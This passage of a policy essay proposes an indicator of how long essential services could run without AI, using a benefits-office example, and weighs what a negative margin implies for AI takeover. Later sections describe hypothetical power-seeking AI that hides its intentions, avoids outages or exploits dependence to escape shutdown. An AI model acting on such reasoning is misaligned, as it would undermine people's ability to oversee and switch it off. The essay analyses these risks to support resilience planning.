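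The margin has a built-in baseline, because zero means that the replacement arrives just as the service is about to fail. It would also fit into Gandhi and colleagues' framework as a measure of coping capacity. They considered including loss of control over AI but found the definitions too undeveloped, and they name excessive reliance on AI and the loss of skills as possible additions. A framework built from public statistics would still take less work and could cover more countries. One of its suggested indicators uses the number of GitHub users as a rough guide to a country's supply of cybersecurity professionals. That number takes minutes to look up, but it doesn't show how many of those professionals could work without a coding agent.

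The trial on Australia produced no time series, and repeating it every year would help only if each repeat used the same sources and somebody kept them up to date.

PCAST's 2024 report comes closer to measuring the two times. One of its ten proposed indicators is the time an organisation needs to rebuild a system from scratch, which is a time-to-recover. Another is how far people can sustain the minimum service by hand when automation fails, and how often they practise. PCAST's example of a minimum service level is that no more than 50,000 people are affected for more than seven days. The report didn't propose subtracting one time from the other, and it covered failures of computer systems in general, not AI in particular.

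Official surveys of AI, by contrast, recur and so show change, but they mostly measure use. The US Census Bureau and Eurostat ask businesses whether they use AI. British financial regulators also ask how important each system is. The share of AI systems that firms rated most important has fallen while the number of such systems has grown, because firms added so many minor ones. The share alone can therefore mislead. The AI indicator avoids this problem by counting essential services instead of AI systems.

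These surveys could become much more useful with two extra questions: what share of your normal work could your staff do tomorrow without AI, and how many days could the rest wait? The backlog formula turns the answers into a rough time-to-survive, and collecting them would cost very little.

### Slow recovery as a warning sign

Ecologists have an idea that might avoid most of this work. Some lakes and fisheries change little for years and then collapse quickly once conditions pass a threshold. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, reviewed evidence that such systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach the threshold. In the simplest model, a disturbance of size x₀ shrinks over time:

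x(t) = x₀e^(−kt)

Here k is the speed of recovery, and half of the disturbance is gone after 0.69 ÷ k days. If k falls from 0.7 to 0.07, halving the disturbance takes about ten days instead of one. At the threshold, k reaches zero and the system doesn't recover.

Veraart and colleagues observed this in the laboratory (*Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, 2012). They put a population of cyanobacteria under gradually increasing stress and disturbed it slightly from time to time. The population took longer to recover as it came closer to collapse.

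Researchers could time how quickly customers return to normal after the small outages that AI services have all the time, but the results could be badly misleading about the margin. Suppose the original benefits office can handle 1,100 cases a day with its AI running. A three-hour outage leaves 225 extra cases, which the office clears at 100 a day in a little over two days. In the later office, the same outage leaves 675 extra cases. But if its newer AI raises total capacity to 3,000 cases a day, the office clears them at 1,000 a day, in less than a day. Recovery has become three times as fast, while the margin after losing all models has fallen from −34 days to −89.

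The signal works for cyanobacteria because the same growth that repairs small losses fails at the threshold. The office repairs small losses with AI, so its recovery speed mostly measures the AI's spare capacity.

Slow recovery can also be a false alarm, since an office may recover slowly because the outage came in its busiest week or because half the staff were on holiday. Suppose 50 of 1,000 services are close to failing. A signal that detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would produce 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations that sometimes collapsed by chance, and found that the records of those collapses often contained the supposed warning signs. Researchers who look only at past disasters may therefore find a pattern that does not predict future ones.

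Recovery times after small outages are still worth recording, if only to spot a slowdown. If an office takes longer each year to notice an outage or to agree on who may order a switch, its time-to-recover is growing, and it can find the reason without waiting for a drill.

### Gaming, secrecy and cost

Organisations that have to report a margin may improve the number instead of the service. Oil stocks are a mild example. A country can meet part of its 90-day obligation with "tickets", which are contracts giving it the right to buy oil stored elsewhere, sometimes abroad. Australia bought tickets and also arranged to store crude oil in the United States. Laidlaw points out that both help Australia meet its obligation, but that it is less clear how much they add to its practical security, since the oil would have to cross an ocean and then be refined. The benefits office could similarly raise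 its reported margin by paying for reserved capacity at a provider whose model it has never connected to its systems.

Under the ticket rules, whoever sells a ticket can't count the oil it covers towards their own obligation. Regulators could usefully copy this safeguard by stopping AI providers from promising the same spare capacity to several customers. Random drills would catch many of the other tricks, such as listing staff who have forgotten how to do the work.

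PCAST would reduce the temptation further by setting no official targets and using the figures to decide where to direct attention. The drawback is that nobody has to improve. The IEA doesn't fine members that fall short, as the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has noted. Australia had promised to return to 90 days by 2026, but in March of that year its energy minister said it didn't plan to, and that its domestic stock rules were enough. Having no target still seems better for the first few years of an AI indicator, because regulators wouldn't yet know what target to set and would need honest figures to find out.

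Secrecy is a harder problem, because a list of the services that fail fastest without AI would be useful to an attacker. PCAST proposes that organisations report confidentially to their sector's government agency, which would publish totals and the names of the organisations that had reported. Totals can still reveal individual results. If a sector has three firms and the published share is 100%, readers know the result for each firm. The agency could combine small sectors or delay publication.

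If only a total is published, outsiders can't check the figures behind it, and no particular firm is embarrassed into improving. PCAST wanted the law to require more public disclosure eventually, and cited the 1986 American rule that makes factories publish their toxic emissions. The comparison is imperfect, because emissions data doesn't help anyone attack a factory, whereas firms' individual reports might help an attacker. Giving independent auditors access to those reports would be a reasonable compromise, especially if the auditors published how far drill results fell short of operators' claims.

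As for cost, many companies already go through hundreds of assessments and audits, and PCAST wanted to replace hundreds of measures of past events with a few dozen forward-looking ones. Sampling keeps the cost of the AI indicator fairly low. If each of 200 services spent ten working days a quarter on its report, the total would be 8,000 working days a year, or about 36 full-time jobs. A larger country wouldn't need a much larger sample, because precision depends mainly on the number of services sampled and hardly at all on the number in the country.

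Drills would cost more than the reports, and maintaining fallbacks would cost far more than either. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that infrastructure operators should preserve ways to rebuild their systems without AI, even though maintaining them alongside AI is expensive. To get back to a time-to-survive of 10 days, the later benefits office would need staff who could handle 1,400 cases a day without AI, seven times its current capacity without AI. Few finance ministries would pay for that without evidence of which services needed it most, and the indicator is one way to get that evidence.

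## What a shrinking margin would show about AI takeover

Suppose a government published the indicator for ten years, and the share of essential services with a negative margin rose every year. Some people would conclude that an AI takeover was becoming easier, and others that hospitals needed better backup plans. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. Time-to-survive and time-to-recover could settle part of the disagreement, but the rest concerns things they don't measure.

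### How dependence could make a takeover easier

The argument that dependence lowers the bar for a takeover runs like this:

1. People control AI only as long as they can stop using it.
2. They will stop using it only if they can afford to.
3. They can afford to only if essential services last until people have replaced the AI, which means that the margin must be positive.
4. Growing dependence shortens the time-to-survive and lengthens the time-to-recover.
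5. Dependence therefore eventually costs people their control. An AI system that seeks power doesn't have to defeat an attempt to switch it off if nobody dares to make one.

This argument is a composite, with different authors supporting different parts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, argues that control depends on the practical ability to stop using a system. An organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to switch off an AI system but still find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. The paper adds that this outcome is not inevitable, since fallbacks, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions all make stopping easier.

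*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a safety-engineering study, describes people who recognise that an AI system should go offline but are unwilling to shut it down because they depend on it. Their dependence may be operational, as when a power grid can't run without the system, or it may be economic, political or psychological, as when a manager has staked a career on the project. The margin measures only operational dependence, so a positive margin would not guarantee that anyone was willing to shut the system down.

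Nobody seems to have stated the third step in terms of time-to-survive and time-to-recover. It is also the weakest step, because people sometimes accept enormous harm to avoid something worse.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why dependence might keep growing. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that hand more decisions to AI. People also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace. A hospital that expects AI to read all its scans in five years might stop training radiologists now. Its time-to-recover would then start to grow before its use of AI did.

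*The enrichment paradox* makes the strongest claim about the loss of skills. In its model, a society that delegates a skill to AI for ten years would need centuries of practice without AI to regain it. According to the paper, current evidence supports the rates of skill decay but not the thresholds the model predicts. A recovery time of centuries is also hard to reconcile with the five years it takes to train a radiologist after the foundation years, unless no teachers or textbooks remain.

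The benefits office in the running example only partly supports the fourth step. As the office grew more dependent on AI, it needed more time to replace AI with people but less time to switch to another company's model.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He rates societal dependence on AI as difficult to reverse and the influence of AI companies as reversible, and he expects each to make the effects of the other worse. A company that many services rely on has more influence over policy, and can use that influence to oppose rules that would reduce the reliance.

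### Why societies might cope

People who expect societies to adapt can point out that societies don't maintain normal levels of service in an emergency. Hospitals rationed saline after Hurricane Maria, and countries used less oil in 2026. The benefits office could also offer a reduced service.

In its later state, the office receives 2,000 cases a day and its staff can handle 200. Suppose it loses every model and responds by accepting only the 500 most urgent cases a day. It also cuts its checks to the minimum, so the same staff can handle 350. The backlog now grows by 150 cases a day instead of 1,800. If the office shortens its training from 20 days to 10, and new staff then raise its daily capacity by 25 cases each day, as before, it can handle all 500 by day 16. The backlog peaks at about 2,000 cases, below the limit of 6,000, so the office never fails at this level of service, whereas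 under normal rules its margin was −89 days.

The office could admit more cases as its capacity grew, and would be back to 2,000 a day on day 76. By then it would have turned away about 69,000 applications. Both sides could accept these figures and still disagree about whether the office had survived.

People may also resist dependence before it becomes deep. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens society's slide towards disaster but none, such as meaningful opposition, that slows it. Jedlička expects conflict, organised resistance and changes of attitude, any of which could halt or reverse the trend. This is a fair criticism of a forecast that only extends current trends, although opposition can arrive too late or fail.

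A society could withdraw AI only in part. An office could let a model recommend decisions but no longer carry them out, which would slow work somewhat, but much less than switching the model off. Barnett's own plan for restraining AI would ban training runs above a certain size and let people keep using existing models, provided those models were not catastrophically dangerous. Services would then keep the AI they relied on, so even a society with a very negative margin could withstand the ban.

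That changes if a catastrophically dangerous model already exists, because governments would then have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one. Barnett suggests that if states didn't trust each other's monitoring of AI chips, they might, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let rival inspectors check that they are off. Restraint therefore requires giving up much less before a dangerous model exists than afterwards, when the margin would matter a great deal.

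The resilience case also rests on slow adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They also cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

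These figures are now old, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. The Pentagon's reliance on Claude for classified work therefore doesn't contradict their analysis, but it shows that adoption can be quick in at least one critical field. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that the speed of progress is strictly limited. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

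In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor write that the American government's efforts to build resilience have been underwhelming, partly because resilience needs many agencies and organisations to work together. They also concede that an attacker can cause harm with AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. The case for resilience therefore rests partly on a forecast of how people behave in emergencies and partly on a plan that governments have yet to carry out.

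### How much warning people would need

Outages usually come without warning, but people who withdraw AI deliberately can choose the date. They can train staff and test replacements while the AI is still working, as the Pentagon did. The later benefits office can last 3.3 days and needs 92 to replace its AI with people, so it could withdraw the AI safely if it began preparing about 89 days beforehand:

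notice needed = time-to-recover − time-to-survive

This is the margin with its sign reversed. A margin of −89 days would be disastrous in a sudden loss, but in a planned withdrawal it means that the office needs three months' notice. (It would need somewhat less in practice, because some of the new staff would start work before the rest had finished training.)

Whether people would get that notice depends on how the danger was discovered. Governments might have months to prepare if researchers found signs in a laboratory that a widely used model might become dangerous, but they would have no time if the model was already sabotaging payment systems. Giving three months' notice would also mean trusting the suspect model with people's benefits for those months, and a model that was seeking power would have the same time to prepare.

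Some of the disagreement about dependence is therefore about how much warning to expect. A fairly negative margin is tolerable to someone who expects AI to misbehave in small ways long before it becomes dangerous, but not to someone who expects it to behave well until it can take over.

### What a negative margin leaves open

A negative margin shows that losing a technology would be harmful, but it isn't evidence that an AI system wants power or could seize it. Most rich countries would have a badly negative margin for losing electricity, and nobody treats that as evidence of a takeover. The Ford method deliberately ignores the cause of a disruption, so its results can't show whether anyone intends to cause one.

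The margin could still affect the risk. Suppose that people would fail to stop a power-seeking AI 20% of the time if their services could manage without AI, and 60% of the time if they couldn't. These numbers are made up, as are the two people in the table:

| | Chance that an AI tries to take over | Risk with a positive margin | Risk with a negative margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
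| Worrier | 20% | 4% | 12% |

Both people should agree that the risk has tripled, but they still disagree by a factor of 20 about how large it is. Better measurements of the margin would not reduce that disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment (an AI causing a catastrophe by acting against its developer's or user's intent) a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero, in which case tripling it would not increase it.

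In the table, the chance of a takeover attempt is fixed. But an AI system that could tell how much people depended on it might be more likely to attempt one when they depended on it heavily, which would widen the gap between the two columns.

A negative margin weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them, they argue, people would shut it down and redesign it immediately, so dangerous systems would never be given important work. That is plausible for the robot but less so for a payment system with no fallback, because this check works only while people can shut a system down without serious disruption.

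Bales separates three kinds of disempowerment: AI systems could dominate people by holding illegitimate power over them, they could take away people's ability to build decent lives, or humanity could lose its influence over how civilisation develops. A long failure of food supplies and payments would do some of the second kind of harm even if no AI gained from it. But Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require AI systems to become extremely powerful. A negative margin does not strengthen the case for expecting this, which Bales considers still speculative.

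Dependence on AI can also give power to the people who control it. If a country can't manage without one company's models, the company can threaten to withdraw them, whether or not the models have any aims of their own. A negative margin for the loss of one provider is fairly direct evidence of this bargaining power.

### When a positive margin doesn't help

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists six things that determine whether people can intervene against an AI system:

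- whether they can find the process that is causing harm
- whether they can observe what it is doing
- whether someone has the authority to act
- whether they can isolate or interrupt it
- how much important functions depend on it
- whether an independent fallback exists

The margin covers the last two. A country could do very well on both and still not notice the danger, or notice it and spend a year disagreeing about who was responsible for acting.

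Rivalry may also keep governments from restricting AI. Barnett points out that a state that slows its own AI development risks falling behind its rivals, so lasting restraint probably requires states to verify what the others are doing. A country whose hospitals could all manage without AI might still keep its AI running for fear that a rival would keep its own.

A society that could live without an AI system might still be unable to switch it off. According to Barnett, a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train can run on a few. People can copy it like any other software, and no state could easily prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

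Some precautions improve the margin while making AI harder to stop. A benefits office that keeps a second AI provider on standby recovers faster from an outage. But if both models share the source of the danger, the office now has two systems to switch off. A fallback helps against a takeover only if it is independent of whatever has gone wrong.

A positive margin also does not protect ordinary people from steadily losing influence without an AI takeover, the process that most concerns Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. They compare a future run on AI with states that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. This loss of influence could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

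To measure that, one would have to reverse the calculation and estimate how long the economy could run if its human workers stopped working. Strikes are effective because, for now, that time is usually a matter of days. If it grew to months and then years, people would lose much of their leverage, even if they could still manage well without AI.

### If somebody prolongs the outage

Estimates from outages and drills assume that everyone wants the service back. Engineers at an AI company repair their network as fast as they can after an outage, but in a takeover somebody might undo their repairs.

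Take the original benefits office, which lasts 10 days and needs 15 to install another model. Suppose an attacker ruins half of all installations just before they finish, so that the office has to start again. On average, it needs two attempts:

15 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 30 days

An attacker can also choose when to strike. If the office already has 3,000 cases waiting, it can last only 3,000 ÷ 600 = 5 days. The margin has fallen from −5 days to −25, although the office has the same staff, software and plans. An attacker might also know which service would fail first, or disable the fallback before interfering with the AI.

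A power-seeking AI might equally have good reason to avoid outages, because each one gives people practice at working without it. A long record of reliable service is therefore poor evidence that people could cope with a hostile system. (It is also what people would see from a system that was simply reliable.)

### Whether zero is a cliff

For most services, the harm doesn't jump when the margin falls below zero, so a negative margin alone doesn't show that withdrawing AI would do intolerable harm. When the bicycle factory no longer had enough saddles, it lost 50 bicycles a day, and the second day was no worse than the first. A service that falls slightly short for ten days may do much less harm than one that stops completely for two. The performance impact, which counts the output lost over the whole outage, is therefore a better guide to the harm from withdrawing AI than whether the margin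 is negative.

Governments would weigh that cost against the danger of leaving the AI on. Write C for the harm from withdrawing the AI, H for the harm from leaving a dangerous AI running, and p for the probability that it is dangerous. Withdrawal does less harm on average if

pH > C, or p > C ÷ H

If C is 1% of H, a 1% chance that the AI is dangerous is enough to justify switching it off. If dependence grows until C is 10% of H, the chance must be at least 10%. People can still withstand a shutdown, but they need stronger evidence of danger to justify one.

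This version of the argument survives the objection and is more convincing than the original. An AI system that hides its intentions would only have to keep people's suspicion below a threshold that rises as they become more dependent on AI, rather than make withdrawal impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust probabilities like p because forecasters' estimates have no solid basis and can differ by orders of magnitude. If they are right, governments would find it even harder to agree that the evidence was strong enough.

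*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Similarly, a hospital that gets through three short outages by exhausting its staff may be unable to cope with a fourth. Its margin before the first outage would then be a poor estimate of its margin before the fourth.

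### Adapting without going back

Time-to-recover also seems to assume that people want the old service back, when they might prefer to build something else. For example, the benefits office could pay every applicant a flat sum immediately and check the claims later. It would then need hardly any caseworkers in the first weeks, and the 92 days it would take to train them would matter much less.

Narayanan and Kapoor adopt a definition of resilience that allows for this. A resilient system doesn't have to return to its previous state as long as it protects its core values and functions. Time-to-recover can allow for this too if the regulator defines the AI's job as getting money to people who need it, instead of deciding 1,800 cases a day.

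A redesign isn't always quicker than a repair, though. The flat payment might need a new law, and it would send money to some people who weren't entitled to it. In Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of redesign, factories gained little from electricity until their owners had rearranged whole buildings around it, and the benefits took about 40 years to appear in productivity statistics. An office should count a redesign towards its recovery time only if it has worked out how long the redesign would take.

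### Results that should change minds

Several disagreements between the two sides are about facts that drills and surveys could establish.

| Question | Result that supports the fear of dependence | Result that supports resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Can services manage without AI in an emergency? | The margin is negative even with rationing and simpler checks | The emergency margin stays positive as AI use grows |
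| Do lost skills come back? | Staff regain their speed more slowly in each year's drill | Staff regain it within days or weeks |
| Is critical work adopting AI slowly? | Time-to-survive falls sharply within a few years | It falls slowly, and fallbacks keep pace |
| Do people stop training in advance? | Training places disappear before AI can do the job | Training places last until a tested replacement exists |
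| Will people switch off AI that they know is faulty? | Operators leave it on because they have no alternative | Operators switch it off and the service copes |

The last row is especially important because it tests what people do when stopping would cause harm. If a hospital keeps using a model it knows is unreliable because it has nobody else to read the scans, it is already in the situation described in the takeover argument, even though the model is not trying to take control. Regulators could ask operators to report such cases.

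The Pentagon's replacement of Claude is slight evidence that society could cope with losing one AI provider, but hardly any evidence that it could cope with losing all AI.

A few years of steady margins would be only partly reassuring. If AI's effects are gradual only at first, as *AI Is Not Normal Technology* suggests, the early figures would look much the same whether change later stayed slow or sped up. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. A sudden fall in time-to-survive across many services after such a change would be strong evidence against slow adoption. A continued slow decline should make those who expect a sudden change less confident in it.

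Publishing the figures could also change them. Jedlička recalls a sociologist's example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will. A forecast of growing dependence on AI could instead prove wrong because people believed it, if a small margin led a government to pay for more staff. An AI company could also cite the same figure to argue that its models had become too important to restrict. To interpret a change in the margin, researchers would need to record what governments and companies did after seeing the previous figure.
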